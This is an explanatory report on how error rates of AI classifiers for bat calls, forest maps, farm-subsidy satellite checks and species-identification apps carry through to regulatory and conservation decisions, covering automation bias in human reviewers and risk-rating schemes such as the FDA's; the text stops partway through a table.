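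Experts also make mistakes. *Operator bias in software-aided bat call identification* reports that people who checked the same kind of software output could produce considerably different species lists, depending partly on their experience. The agency prefers reviewers to accept a listed-species label unless they can clearly explain why the call could not belong to that species. They can often do this when the call came from a red bat near branches, but it is much harder when it came from a little brown bat, whose calls overlap with the Indiana bat's, so some false findings will survive the check.

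The developer commissions the survey that the expert works on and usually benefits if the expert rejects the label. The agency limits this conflict of interest by requiring the expert's résumé and a written justification for each rejected finding. Surveyors must also keep all original recordings for five years in case the agency asks for them.

### What each mistake costs

If a survey wrongly indicates that an endangered bat species is absent, a developer can fell trees in which females are raising young. Under the guidelines, small projects on the outer edge of a known colony's range require no species-specific protection in the project area after a valid negative survey. Nocera and colleagues add that managers may wrongly drop seasonal limits on logging, or allow controlled burning and military training with smoke and live ammunition. The mistake can last five years, and few people would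 have a reason to look for the bats again.

A false presence can delay or move a project, or make the developer pay for protective measures that don't help any bats. It can also affect nearby projects, because the agency counts acoustic detections as records. A false detection of a northern long-eared bat would create a circle of about 7 square miles, or about 20 for an Indiana bat, in which later developers generally can't survey to show that the species is absent. Once the agency has accepted a finding of presence, another survey with the standard effort can't reverse it.

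Which mistake is more common depends on how rare the bats are. Suppose 1,000 developers each survey a site, and northern long-eared bats live at 50 of them. Surveys that work as planned would find the bats at 45 of those sites. If the software also falsely reported them at a quarter of the other sites, as it did in North Carolina, there would be about 240 false findings, and only one in six reports of the bats would be right. Roby and Jordan chose an area where they expected confusion, so the usual rate is probably lower. Even so, the risk of a false finding gives developers a strong reason to pay for an expert check.

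Even when the software identifies a species correctly, managers may still lack information they need. *Maximum likelihood estimator and nightly acoustic count values as weight of evidence* (2023) points out that acoustic surveys can't distinguish a maternity colony from bats that aren't breeding. Surveyors who catch a bat in a net can see whether it is a breeding female and then follow it by radio to its roost.

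### Expert checks in the British Bat Survey

In the British Bat Survey, experts routinely check labels before the results are used to estimate national trends. According to Ammar and colleagues, the experts review uncertain calls, particularly those of rare or difficult species, and the verified calls are then used to train the software. Ammar and colleagues recommend setting performance thresholds before any use in policy, ideally with the people who will use the results.

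A single wrong label can decide the status of a wood in the American system but hardly changes a national trend in the British one. Software updates, such as retraining on verified calls, are a bigger problem for the British survey because it compares results across years. The survey also saves money by storing only some of its audio, which may make it difficult to rerun old recordings with the new version. The American agency judges each project separately, so it has less need to compare years.

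### Regulating software through the decision

The Fish and Wildlife Service influences bat-call software by deciding which survey results to accept as evidence under the Endangered Species Act. Its requirements apply when someone uses a program to find out whether a listed bat lives on a project site. A program that fails its tests can stay on sale, and a hobbyist can use any version. The American procedure involves no AI law, and the EU's AI Act would put a bat-call identifier in its lowest risk tier.

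The agency also controls the rest of the procedure, so it can compensate for weaknesses in the software. When its tests showed that the programs miss rare bats on quiet nights, it kept the programs and changed what a high p-value means. It also sets rules for where microphones go, which nights count and who may overrule a label. A law that regulated only the software provider would not cover any of these steps.

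This depends on one agency that knows which decision the software supports and can refuse bad evidence. It also depends on good tests, and the agency has made little use of field evidence. In 2019 it was exploring tests on recordings made close to where people had caught bats, and on recordings from places where a species is known not to live, such as Newfoundland for Indiana bats. It planned to give these results less weight than the library tests, because bats sometimes stray and a detector can miss a bat that is there. Roby and Jordan's survey was a test of this kind, and a program that had already been approved produced false findings at a quarter of the sites.

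## How map errors reach decisions on forests, trade and farm payments

Unlike bat-call software, land-cover maps usually have no single agency controlling how they are used in decisions. The same kind of map can support a country's climate report, an importer's paperwork and a farmer's subsidy claim.

A land-cover map divides the ground into small squares called pixels and gives each a class such as forest, cropland or water. Some satellites measure the visible and infrared light the ground reflects, while others send out microwaves, which pass through cloud, and measure the echo. People supply examples of places whose cover they know, and a classifier learns what each class looks like in the measurements and labels the remaining pixels. On a map of change, the classes describe two dates, for example "forest in 2000, cleared by 2010".

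### Why counting pixels gives the wrong area

Counting the pixels labelled as cleared is the easiest way to estimate how much forest a region has lost, but the count can be wrong. As with the lynx photos, it is accurate only if false and missed clearings happen to cancel out. *Satellite Data Shows Resilience of Tigrayan Farmers in Crop Cultivation* (2023), which measures wartime changes in Ethiopian cropland, warns that pixel counts can't give reliable areas because every map contains classification errors.

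Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2013), in *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change*, set out the usual remedy. Experts label a random sample of points from each class on the map, using better images or a more careful method than the map-makers did. The estimate is then:

cleared area = total area × sum over map classes of (class's share of the map × share of its checked points that are really cleared)

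Suppose a map shows 10,000 hectares as cleared in a region of 1,000,000 hectares. Experts check sample points and find that 80 percent of those in the "cleared" class were actually cleared, as were 0.5 percent of those in the rest of the region. The estimated cleared area is then 8,000 hectares from the "cleared" class plus 4,950 (0.005 × 990,000) from the rest, or 12,950 in total. The map's figure is about 23 percent below that estimate.

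The map is still 99.3 percent accurate overall. For clearing, its precision (which map-makers call "user's accuracy") is 80 percent and its recall ("producer's accuracy") is 62 percent. Multiplying the mapped area by precision and dividing by recall gives the same 12,950 hectares. Counting pixels underestimates a class's area whenever the map misses more of that class than it falsely adds.

The corrected figure has its own uncertainty, which a pixel count does not show. If the experts check 100 points in the cleared class and 1,000 in the rest, they find about five missed clearings, each representing 990 hectares. The 95 percent interval is about 12,950 ± 4,400 hectares, which includes the map's original 10,000. The experts can also make mistakes, and wrongly marking two in every thousand uncleared points as cleared would add nearly 2,000 hectares to the estimate.

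Olofsson and colleagues give a fuller invented example, in which a map shows less forest loss and more forest gain than a checked sample. The map shows 18,000 hectares of loss and 13,500 of gain, while the sample gives 21,158 ± 6,158 and 11,686 ± 3,756. Both intervals include the mapped figures, so either figure could still be correct. But the best estimate of net loss rises from 4,500 hectares using the map alone to about 9,500 using the sample.

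The method has also changed real figures. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) reports an overall accuracy of 99 percent for its map, but the error-adjusted area of tree crops was 1.26 times the mapped area. The researchers applied that factor to countries where tree crops are scarce. This is a reasonable way to get a continental total, but it assumes that the map's errors are similar in all those countries. They also point out that the adjustment does not change any pixels. A government can therefore use the corrected total to estimate how much coffee grows in a country, but the correction does not help a farmer whose coffee the map shows as forest.

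### Payments for avoided deforestation

Under REDD+, a United Nations framework, developing countries can receive money for reducing emissions from deforestation. One way to calculate those emissions is to multiply the estimated area of forest lost by the carbon dioxide released per hectare. An error in the area therefore causes a proportional error in the emissions and can affect the payment. Olofsson and colleagues expected uncertainty in the area to be tied to the financial incentives, and REDD+ Costa Rica lists their guidance in its annex of reference articles, *Anexo 5. Artículos de referencia*.

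Suppose the region above had 15,000 hectares of mapped clearing in an earlier period and 10,000 now, with the same error rates in both. A pixel count gives a saving of 5,000 hectares. The corrected areas are 16,925 and 12,950 hectares, a saving of 3,975, so a funder who pays by pixel count pays about a quarter too much. If someone corrects only the earlier period, the apparent saving grows to 6,925 hectares. A country that improves its method between two reports can therefore change its payment without changing how much forest is cleared, unless it recalculates the earlier figure.

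Correcting both periods removes the bias, but the estimated saving is now a small difference between two uncertain numbers. With 1,100 checked points in each period, the estimate is 3,975 ± 6,300 hectares, so the true saving could be zero. The experts would need to check about two and a half times as many points to distinguish it from zero.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the few missed clearings in the large area that the map shows as unchanged. *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* (Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues, 2020) deals with this problem. The same problem arose in the lynx survey, where a handful of missed animals determined the standard error.

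### Forest maps under the EU deforestation regulation

Map errors about single places can matter more under the EU's deforestation regulation than in a national total, because compliance depends on what happened on specific plots of land. The regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soy and wood, and products made from them. Companies may sell these in the EU only if producing them did not involve turning forest into farmland after 31 December 2020. For wood, the harvest must not have degraded the forest either. The company that puts the goods on the market must give the coordinates of the land they came from and, unless the country counts as low-risk, assess the risk of deforestation there.

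After several postponements, the EU's deforestation regulation is due to apply to large and medium-sized companies from 30 December 2026 and to most micro and small ones from 30 June 2027 (Mercer (2026), *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test*). In September the trade press reported that the start looked certain (Condon (2026), *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone*). Because the regulation does not apply yet, there is no record of how importers and authorities handle map errors under it.

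To assess the risk, a company needs to know whether a plot was forest in 2020. The European Commission's research centre publishes a free world map for this purpose, with pixels 10 metres across. Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2026) describe in *GFC2020* how they built its second version from 35 existing datasets. They first merged everything that showed tree cover around 2020. They then removed trees that don't count as forest, such as those in cities, on cropland or shorter than 5 metres, and dropped patches smaller than half a hectare. The merging and removal follow fixed yes-or-no rules, so the EU's AI Act might not treat this last stage of making the map as AI, although many of the input datasets come from classifiers.

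Experts checked the map at about 21,600 points around the world. Overall accuracy was 91.5 percent and recall for forest was 91.8 percent, but precision was 82 percent, so nearly a fifth of the mapped forest is not forest. The map shows 4,562 million hectares of forest, 9.5 percent more than countries reported to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The difference is roughly 400 million hectares, an area larger than India. An estimate that uses the checked points to adjust for the map's errors nearly matches the countries' figure.

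The errors also differ by region. In Africa 24.6 percent of the mapped forest was not forest, compared with 12.5 percent in Asia. In Oceania the bigger problem was that the map missed 25 percent of the forest.

#### Cocoa and coffee that look like forest

Many of these errors are hard to avoid, because the regulation defines forest partly by how people use the land. Cocoa or coffee grown in the shade of taller trees is farmland, even if the trees are as tall and dense as in a forest, and such farms look much like forest from above. The map-makers tried to remove them, but their rule for agroforestry (crops grown among trees) took out only 2.45 million of the 578 million hectares of tree cover they excluded. They acknowledge that the world's agroforestry is still significantly underestimated. The map showed about 20 percent of the checked points with farm trees as forest, with a cluster of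 these errors in West Africa, especially Cameroon.

Bourgoin and colleagues also compared their forest map with separate crop maps. Where the crop maps gave at least a 90 percent probability of a crop, the forest map showed forest on 6 percent of the cocoa land in Ivory Coast and Ghana, 7 percent of the oil palm land worldwide, and 31 percent of the rubber land in several Asian and West African countries. The crop maps contain errors too, so these figures are only a rough guide.

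The map could therefore be wrong about most of the farms it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cocoa farms stand on land that was forest in 2020. With 92 percent recall, the map flags 18 of them. If it also wrongly flags 6 percent of the other 980, that adds 59 farms, and fewer than one in four flagged farms stands on land that was forest in 2020. If it wrongly flags 31 percent, the rate for rubber, about one in eighteen does.

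#### Who has to disprove the map

The map is optional and has no legal force, so whether a plot falls inside its forest area doesn't settle whether the plot complies with the rules. But Bourgoin and colleagues write that a plot inside needs further assessment, and the company that sells the goods in the EU is responsible for that assessment. The company can use a better local map, photos with coordinates, visits or documents. Bourgoin and colleagues expect these checks to clear most wrongly flagged plots. They worry more about forest that the map missed, because a farm cut out of that forest will look like old farmland.

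That order of concern makes sense for catching deforestation, but it leaves others to deal with the false alarms. The importer has the legal duty but needs the farmer's evidence to meet it. Mercer notes that even a small producer outside Europe can face requests for records when a larger EU buyer needs them. A grower with no old photos or land papers may struggle to show what stood on a plot in 2020. The importer might find it cheaper to buy elsewhere than to investigate, and then nobody would establish that the map was wrong.

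Missed forest creates a different problem, because companies can choose their map. *Assessing the Suitability of Available Global Forest Maps as Reference Tools* (2025) examined 21 public maps against the regulation's criteria and rated eight as suitable, though most failed to meet all the requirements. Bourgoin and colleagues report that their map agreed with regional and national ones over only 66 to 87 percent of the area, depending on the place. A company could try several maps and cite one that shows no forest on its supplier's land. American bat surveyors can't pick software by its results in this way, because they must name it in advance. The freedom to choose a map is useful because a local map is often better than a global one, but requiring companies to report every map they consulted would make the choice visible.

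A plot's status can also change when someone updates the map. *Mapping Global Forest Cover of the Year 2020* reports a preliminary accuracy of 76 percent for the first version, which missed forest more often than it marked forest where there was none. The second version erred the other way. *Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison* (Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the third, dated November 2025, is more accurate and that its global forest area is very close to the Food and Agriculture Organization's figure. A farm can be outside the forest in one version and inside it in the next, even though both describe the same land in the same year. An importer who records the result of a check but not the map version couldn't explain the difference.

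### Satellite checks on farm payments

The EU also uses satellites to check the subsidies it pays farmers by the hectare. Its Area Monitoring System is compulsory in every member state under the current farm policy. Agence Europe's *Positive report from European Commission on delivery model for 2023-2027 CAP* says that all of them now run it and can use it to check whether farmers meet the conditions without visiting the farm.

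#### From image to red flag

The classifier's job here is easier than mapping a continent from scratch, because the authorities already have the outline of every field and the farmer's declaration of what grows there. The software only has to check whether the images fit the declaration. *Big Earth Data and Machine Learning for Sustainable and Resilient Agriculture* (2022) describes one such system, which trains a classifier on farmers' declarations and satellite images from the whole growing season. The system then picks out the fields where the classifier is most confident and raises an alarm if its prediction for a field keeps contradicting the declaration.

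Training on declarations is cheap and works if most farmers tell the truth. But if many farmers in an area make the same false claim, the model may learn the false label. Requiring repeated mismatches guards against errors from a single bad image, but not against errors on a field that looks unusual all season because of wet soil or late sowing.

Ireland's system for checking farm payments covers 1.3 million fields and relies mainly on radar, because clouds often block the other satellite's view. According to gov.ie, the Irish government's website, green means that the field complies, yellow that the result is inconclusive and needs more processing, and red that the system classifies the field as non-compliant and the payment may fall. A field can turn red because of a building, the wrong crop or no sign of farming. Irish Farmers Journal's *What is the eye in the sky doing in 2025* reports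 that the department pays for both green and yellow fields, and that even bales stacked in a corner might count as a new ineligible feature.

#### How a farmer can contest the result

The farmer receives an online notification for a red field and can accept the finding, reject it or withdraw the field from the claim. The Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine's *Important opportunity to correct BISS applications without any penalty* (2026) presents the notifications as a chance to correct mistakes without penalty. This protects farmers well in one respect, because they learn about the error before it costs them money.

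Rejecting a finding takes more effort than accepting it. In 2025 the farmer had to go to the field and take a photo with the department's app, which records the location, and could not change the reply later. Deadlines are short. The first notifications of 2026 went out from 24 June, with replies due by 8 July, and the third round was scheduled for mid-August, with replies due by 1 September (Agriland's *Nearly 1,500 AMS notifications issued to farmers* (2026)). By then some cereal fields may hold only stubble, which is poor evidence of what grew there. A farmer who doesn't respond risks a late or reduced payment.

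Poland and the Netherlands have similar procedures. Polish farmers had until 15 September 2026 to deal with fields marked red or yellow (Topagrar.pl, *ARiMR wykrywa niezgodności w dopłatach 2026. Rolnicy mają czas do 15 września*, 2026). Dutch authorities increasingly use satellite images to judge claims for environmental payments, and farmers can submit counter-evidence (Nieuwe Oogst, *Een satelliet ziet veel, maar lang niet alles*, 2026).

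The replies give a rough idea of how often Irish farmers think the system is wrong. In June 2025 the department sent 1,538 notifications about possible buildings or other artificial surfaces. Farmers replied to about 81 percent of them by the deadline, and rejected the finding in roughly a fifth of those replies (258) (Agriland's *Over 5,500 AMS notifications sent to farmers this year* (2025)). The year before, 140 of the roughly 845 farmers who replied, or about a sixth, rejected the finding (Agriland's *DAFM* (2024)).

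These shares are not error rates. Some farmers may have rejected correct findings, and others may have accepted wrong ones because the subsidy on a few square metres was not worth a trip to the field to take a photo. The photo requirement probably discouraged some objections. Only 40 of the 140 farmers who objected in 2024 sent a photo in time, and in 2025 farmers sent 179 photos with 258 objections.

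A farmer who accepts a false "farm road" finding to save an hour could also be agreeing to repay money from several seasons. If the department finds an ineligible feature, it has to check whether the feature was there in earlier years. If it was, the department reduces the payments for those years too and may add a penalty.

*Crop identification using deep learning on LUCAS crop cover photos* (2023) explains that photos also help the authorities when the images are inconclusive. It tests software that recognises the crop in a photo. If a paying agency used such software to review farmers' objections to a classifier's labels, a second classifier would be checking the first, and the agency would need separate error rates for it.

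#### What the quality checks can find

EU law requires each country to assess the quality of its monitoring system every year. Objections can't replace this assessment because they reveal only false alarms, as with the fishing closures.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks a sample of payments, estimated that 3.9 percent of the EU's spending on farming and the environment in 2025 contained errors, up from 2.6 percent in 2024 (Agronews' *Τροφή για σκέψη ενόψει Πολυετούς τα σφάλματα από 2,6% στο 3,9%*). The estimate covers errors of every kind, so it can't show whether satellite monitoring is missing more of them. Part of the rise may also be due to which payments the auditors happened to sample.

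### Who sees the error and who pays for it

The table compares the three uses of satellite maps. In it, a false alarm means that the map wrongly shows clearing, forest or a breach of the rules.

| | Payments for avoided deforestation | Deforestation regulation | Farm payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the decision concerns | A country's or region's total | One plot | One field |
| Who sees a false alarm | Only someone who checks a sample | The importer and perhaps the farmer | The farmer |
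| Who pays for it | The country, through a smaller payment | The importer, or a farmer who loses a buyer | The farmer, in time or money |
| Who sees a miss | Only someone who checks a sample | Perhaps nobody | Perhaps nobody |
| Who pays for it | The funder and the climate | The forest | Taxpayers |

Farm payments have the best protection against false alarms, because the farmer who loses money gets a message, a deadline and a way to object. Under the deforestation regulation, a cocoa grower in Cameroon has no account to log into, and the people who know the land best may never learn which map counted against them. Importers could offer similar protection by telling suppliers which map flagged their plot and what evidence would clear it.

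Misses need a different remedy, since no one affected has a reason to report them. A farm agency could check a random sample, as is already done for payments for avoided deforestation. If 1 percent of Ireland's 1.3 million fields were wrongly green or yellow, that would be 13,000 fields, more than twice the 5,589 notifications sent in 2025. Inspecting 1,000 of the 1.3 million fields at random would estimate the rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. However, inspectors would have to bother many farmers whom the system had already cleared, which satellite monitoring was meant to avoid.

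## How labels lose their error rates on the way to the decision

When one team in a decision pipeline gives its results to the next, it often passes on the label or number without the error rate, the software version or the test conditions. For example, an importer may record the result of a forest check but not the map version.

Companies buy biodiversity credits to pay landowners for restoring nature, and the payment depends partly on a score calculated from wildlife records. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,403 expert-checked labels from Kenyan credit data. One part of the score measures diversity as the number of equally common species that would give the same level of diversity. It was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 with the experts' corrections, so the submitted figure was 65 percent too high. A buyer who saw only the submitted figure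 couldn't have known it was wrong. The comparison covers all the labels, whether software or people assigned them, so it doesn't measure AI error alone.

### Reuse that the developers don't know about

Labels can lose their error rates when another team uses a model's predictions without the developers knowing. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls the systems that take in these predictions "undeclared consumers". An engineer with a deadline might take the predictions from a shared file or log because they are the easiest to get. The developers can't warn that engineer's team about a known weakness or foresee how changing the model will affect the team's work.

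Even improving the model can cause errors, because if the other team has adjusted its system to the model's usual mistakes, that system will be wrong as soon as the developers fix them. Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access and attaching information to every prediction about the model that produced it and how to use it. They argue from experience and don't measure how common the problem is. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists undeclared consumers among the problems that build up in AI systems.

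Developers can't restrict access to a classifier like SpeciesNet, because anyone can download it. The EU's AI Act doesn't make up for this, because it adds duties for a new use only if that use is high-risk.

### Plant names that nobody has checked

Pl@ntNet, an app that names a plant from a photo, shares its records through the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), where anyone can download species records from around the world. Pl@ntNet's *OpenData* page lists two datasets there, one with human validation and one without. According to *Pl@ntNet automatically identified occurrences* (Affouard, Joly and colleagues, 2023), a record enters the second only if the classifier's top score is above 0.9 and the species is on a trusted checklist for the country.

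By November 2024 the two datasets held 13,856,500 records, and software alone had identified 87 percent of them, or about 12 million (Pl@ntNet, 2024). Affouard and colleagues state the cutoff but give no measured error rate or classifier version. If 2 percent of the software's identifications were wrong, about 240,000 records would have the wrong name. The checklist can't remove records that confuse one species with another when both grow in the country.

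Other databases copy the records. France's national nature inventory, INPN, and a Swedish biodiversity portal both list the machine-identified dataset with the same note by Affouard and colleagues that only an algorithm identified the plants. But the note describes the dataset as a whole, and a researcher who downloads all the records for a region gets rows from many datasets. The source list for one GBIF download shows 4,857 records from the machine-identified set, 1,931 from French botanical conservatories and 1,881 from iNaturalist, a website where users identify each other's photos of wildlife. The list names the Pl@ntNet dataset, so a careful researcher could remove its records. It also gives a version number, 1.8, but it refers to the dataset, not the classifier.

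Pl@ntNet's first release of these records contained about 6 million. In a forum discussion, *Pl@ntNet are now available in GBIF (including unverified records)*, one user worried that GBIF searches might offer no easy way to filter out automatic identifications. Part of the difficulty is the format. According to Alison, Pegoraro and colleagues in *Insect monitoring without pitfalls*, Darwin Core, the usual standard for sharing species records, can't express the details about AI and uncertain identifications that automatic insect sensors produce. They recommend giving each model a unique identifier and usually keeping the raw data so that others can check the labels. *Ten rules for robust taxonomy in ecological datasets* advises ecologists to document who identified each organism, where and when. If software made the identification, they would have to document its version too.

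Human agreement doesn't always add a check. iNaturalist calls a record "research grade" once enough users agree on the species. The forum post *Issue with users automatically agreeing to an identification* describes records reaching that grade after one user accepts the software's top suggestion and another agrees without looking closely. The post reports this for several obscure species that no expert watches over.

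The evidence for this loop is a set of cases that one user noticed, but average accuracy is much higher than those cases suggest. In 2024, volunteers reviewed a sample of 10,000 observations for iNaturalist and found 95 percent of the research-grade records correct. The loop could still affect obscure species, because they make up so few of the records that the average would hardly change even if most of their names were wrong.

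### Problems that surface years later

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who build AI for areas such as health, farming and conservation for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021). Of these, 23 worked in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in Africa. The researchers call data problems "data cascades" when their harmful effects compound in later steps. Ninety-two percent of the interviewees had experienced at least one, and 45.3 percent had experienced two or more in a single project.

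The slowest cascades took two to three years to appear, almost always after release. They typically began when developers trained a model on clean data and then used it in messier conditions. A road-safety team in India found that a slight camera movement could make its system miss traffic violations.

Among the interviewees, 20.8 percent blamed poor documentation between organisations. Teams had to discard part or all of a dataset, and mostly discovered the problem by chance when someone went through the records by hand.

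In one case, an Indian team built a model to predict where poachers would strike, and the patrollers who received the predictions said the places were wrong. The team then learned that most poaching attacks were missing from its data. If the patrollers had followed the model, they might have concentrated on some areas and left others open to poachers. A test on the same data could not have revealed the gap, because the test would have lacked the same attacks.

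The percentages are self-reported, and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, so the 92 percent figure doesn't apply to AI projects in general. The interviews show that these problems are familiar to people who build such systems, but they don't show how often the problems changed a decision.

### Updates that nobody records

iNaturalist retrains its identification software regularly. loarie (2024), in *New Computer Vision Model (v2.11) with 1,256 new taxa*, announced a version that could name 84,878 species and other groups, up from 83,622. In a comment, a user was pleased that it now included a common lawn weed, after uploading photos of it for about six months. Until that day the software couldn't suggest this plant to anyone. Records of it could now rise sharply without any change in the lawns, and records of similar plants could fall.

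Nobody seems to have measured that effect for the weed, but the wind-farm test in California found a similar distortion in its eagle records. An agency that doesn't know about an update can't correct for the false trend it causes.

Passing on one error rate wouldn't be enough for software that changes this often. iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* reports that its accuracy figures sometimes drifted from month to month, possibly in part because the test photos differed. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old version until someone has vetted the new one, though the frozen copy goes out of date. Recording the version next to each label takes less work and at least shows which labels to redo.

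### When everyone uses the same classifier

Two surveys that find the same species normally support each other, but less so if both used the same software. BirdNET can identify more than 6,500 bird species, and companies and scientists have adopted it rapidly, according to *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring*. If it mistakes some frog's call for a rare owl, it will probably make the same mistake for every group that records the frog.

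Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the owl lives in a valley. A survey reports it 80 percent of the time if it is there and 10 percent if it isn't. One positive survey raises the chance to 47 percent, and a second with independent errors raises it to 88 percent. If the second survey always repeats the first one's result, the chance stays at 47 percent, though someone who reads both reports would probably still think the owl is almost certainly there. Real surveys fall between these two cases because they record different sounds.

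Sculley and colleagues note that combining several models often works well because their errors are uncorrelated. Roby and Jordan's bat study found repeated errors within a single survey, where one program made the same false identification at all 12 sites. Separate monitoring programmes may mislead each other in the same way, but this is untested, and testing it would mean comparing their mistakes.

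Switching to another company's model may not help with rarely photographed species. Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 10,000 iNaturalist photos of Colombian vertebrates and found that accuracy depended strongly on how many photos of a species existed worldwide. For species at the 10th percentile of available photos, predicted accuracy was 6 to 12 percent in most animal groups and 41 percent for mammals. Newer models may do better, but if the cause is a shortage of photos, any model trained on the same public collections is likely to be weak on the same species.

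### How often reviewers catch a wrong label

Many pipelines rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, and a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors in some.

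The workers caught 82 percent of errors such as a wrong digit, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Confusing two similar gazelles is probably closer to this last kind of error than to a wrong digit, though a wildlife expert knows more about gazelles than these workers knew about emissions.

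Some of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A bonus for the best performers made no difference. People who distrusted AI did better than those who liked it. Beck and colleagues also warn against measuring quality by agreement between reviewers who all saw the same suggestion, which is the same shared-error problem that arises with surveys.

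Specialists are also susceptible to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, by Dratsch and colleagues, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in brain scans with and without AI. The table gives percentages by the readers' experience.

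| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Healthy scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7 | 19.8 | 63.3 | 23.3 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 | 60.0 | 46.7 |
| High | 82.3 | 45.5 | 63.3 | 63.3 |

Experience fully protected readers in one experiment but only partly in the other. Each aneurysm figure comes from only 30 readings, and the mammography system was simulated and was wrong on 30 percent of images after the first ten. Neither experiment therefore gives a rate for ordinary clinics.

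Another experiment found a much smaller effect. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants judged X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. On these figures, the feedback helps overall if it is right more than about a quarter of the time. The harm may have been smaller because participants had already formed their own opinions, but this is a guess, since the tasks and readers also differed. It would still be easy to have wildlife reviewers name the animal before they see the software's label.

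### Telling reviewers about errors and scores

Reviewers might be more careful if they knew the error rate, but the evidence is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an experiment in which 175 students played doctors with an AI assistant. Some were told that it was wrong 20 percent of the time, some that it was right 80 percent of the time, and some nothing. The paper reports that a warning about errors reduced the bias people picked up from the AI. By contrast, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even though they knew the system was unreliable.

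A confidence score could also steer the reviewer. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* argues this about software that estimates how much of an essay an AI wrote. A figure such as 87 percent looks precise, so it may anchor a teacher's judgement before they read the essay closely. This is only an analogy for wildlife labels, but a reviewer who sees "Tawny Owl, 0.999" may plausibly listen less carefully than one who sees only the recording. BirdNET gave scores that high to implausible owl detections in Abu Dhabi. A team could use the score to choose which recordings to review but hide it from the reviewer.

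### Checking a random sample instead of the flagged cases

Reviewing a random sample of all the records catches misses that reviewers of flagged cases never see, and it gives an error rate that can be sent along with the data. But reviewers spend most of their time on records that are correct.

Lin and colleagues reduce the cost by choosing records for expert review at random, with a higher chance for those whose label is uncertain and whose correction could change the score a lot. A cow labelled "lion" adds a rare species and can raise the payment, while a mix-up between two common, closely related species barely changes the score. Weights then correct for the unequal chances, as in design-based supervised learning.

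In the Kenyan data, estimating the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points took a median of 603 checks this way, compared with 814 when every record had the same chance of being checked. Estimating the diversity score to within 5 percent took 250 checks instead of 500, using a method that relies on a statistical model of the errors. Those 250 checks covered less than 1 percent of the records, and the resulting range contained the true score in 96 of 100 trial runs.

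These savings were measured on the assumption that the experts are always right. If reviewers see the submitted labels first and accept half of the wrong ones, a dataset with 13 percent wrong labels will appear to have 6.5 percent, even if the sample is well chosen.

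## How to rate a classifier by its place in the decision pipeline

Checking a sample of labels takes time and money, so someone has to decide which classifiers need it. The EU's AI Act does not require it for a species classifier, no matter what decision depends on the labels. But drug regulators, bank supervisors and the US government, each in their own field, rate a model partly by how much a decision relies on its output. Much of their reasoning also applies to wildlife surveys, though they designed their schemes for other uses.

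### Influence and consequence in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medicines are safe and effective, and companies increasingly use AI to produce the evidence for those decisions. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) recommends seven steps for showing that an AI model can be trusted. A company first defines the question the model helps to answer, then describes the model's exact role and any other evidence on that question, and then assesses the model's risk. In the other four steps, it plans tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

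A model's risk is the possibility that its output leads to a wrong and harmful decision, so the same model can have different ratings in different roles. FDA rates two parts of this risk separately. Model influence is how much the output contributes compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm follows if the decision is wrong, which doesn't depend on how the model is used.

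In one hypothetical example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants an AI model to pick out the trial participants who can safely go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. The model alone decides who goes home, so its influence is high. A wrong choice could leave someone without proper treatment, so the consequence of an error is also high. Together, these ratings make the model high-risk.

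In the other example, a camera system checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. The consequence is again high, because a wrong volume can lead to dosing errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from every batch, so FDA rates the model's influence as low and the risk as medium.

The vial check has the same limit as a wildlife survey with a verified subsample. A sample can show that a batch is underfilled, but it will usually miss a single bad vial that the camera passed. Likewise, checking a sample of photos protects a population estimate but does little to protect a decision that depends on one photo.

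Combining influence and consequence comes from V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for computer simulations of medical devices. FDA adapted the standard's concepts to AI but not its detailed tests, because those are for physics-based models. The FDA guidance isn't binding, and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes it as a draft.

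Regulators of medical software use a related grid, published in 2014 by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. It assigns software a category from I (lowest) to IV (highest) based on the patient's condition and the role of the software's output.

| Patient's condition | Output used to treat or diagnose | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
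| Critical | IV | III | II |
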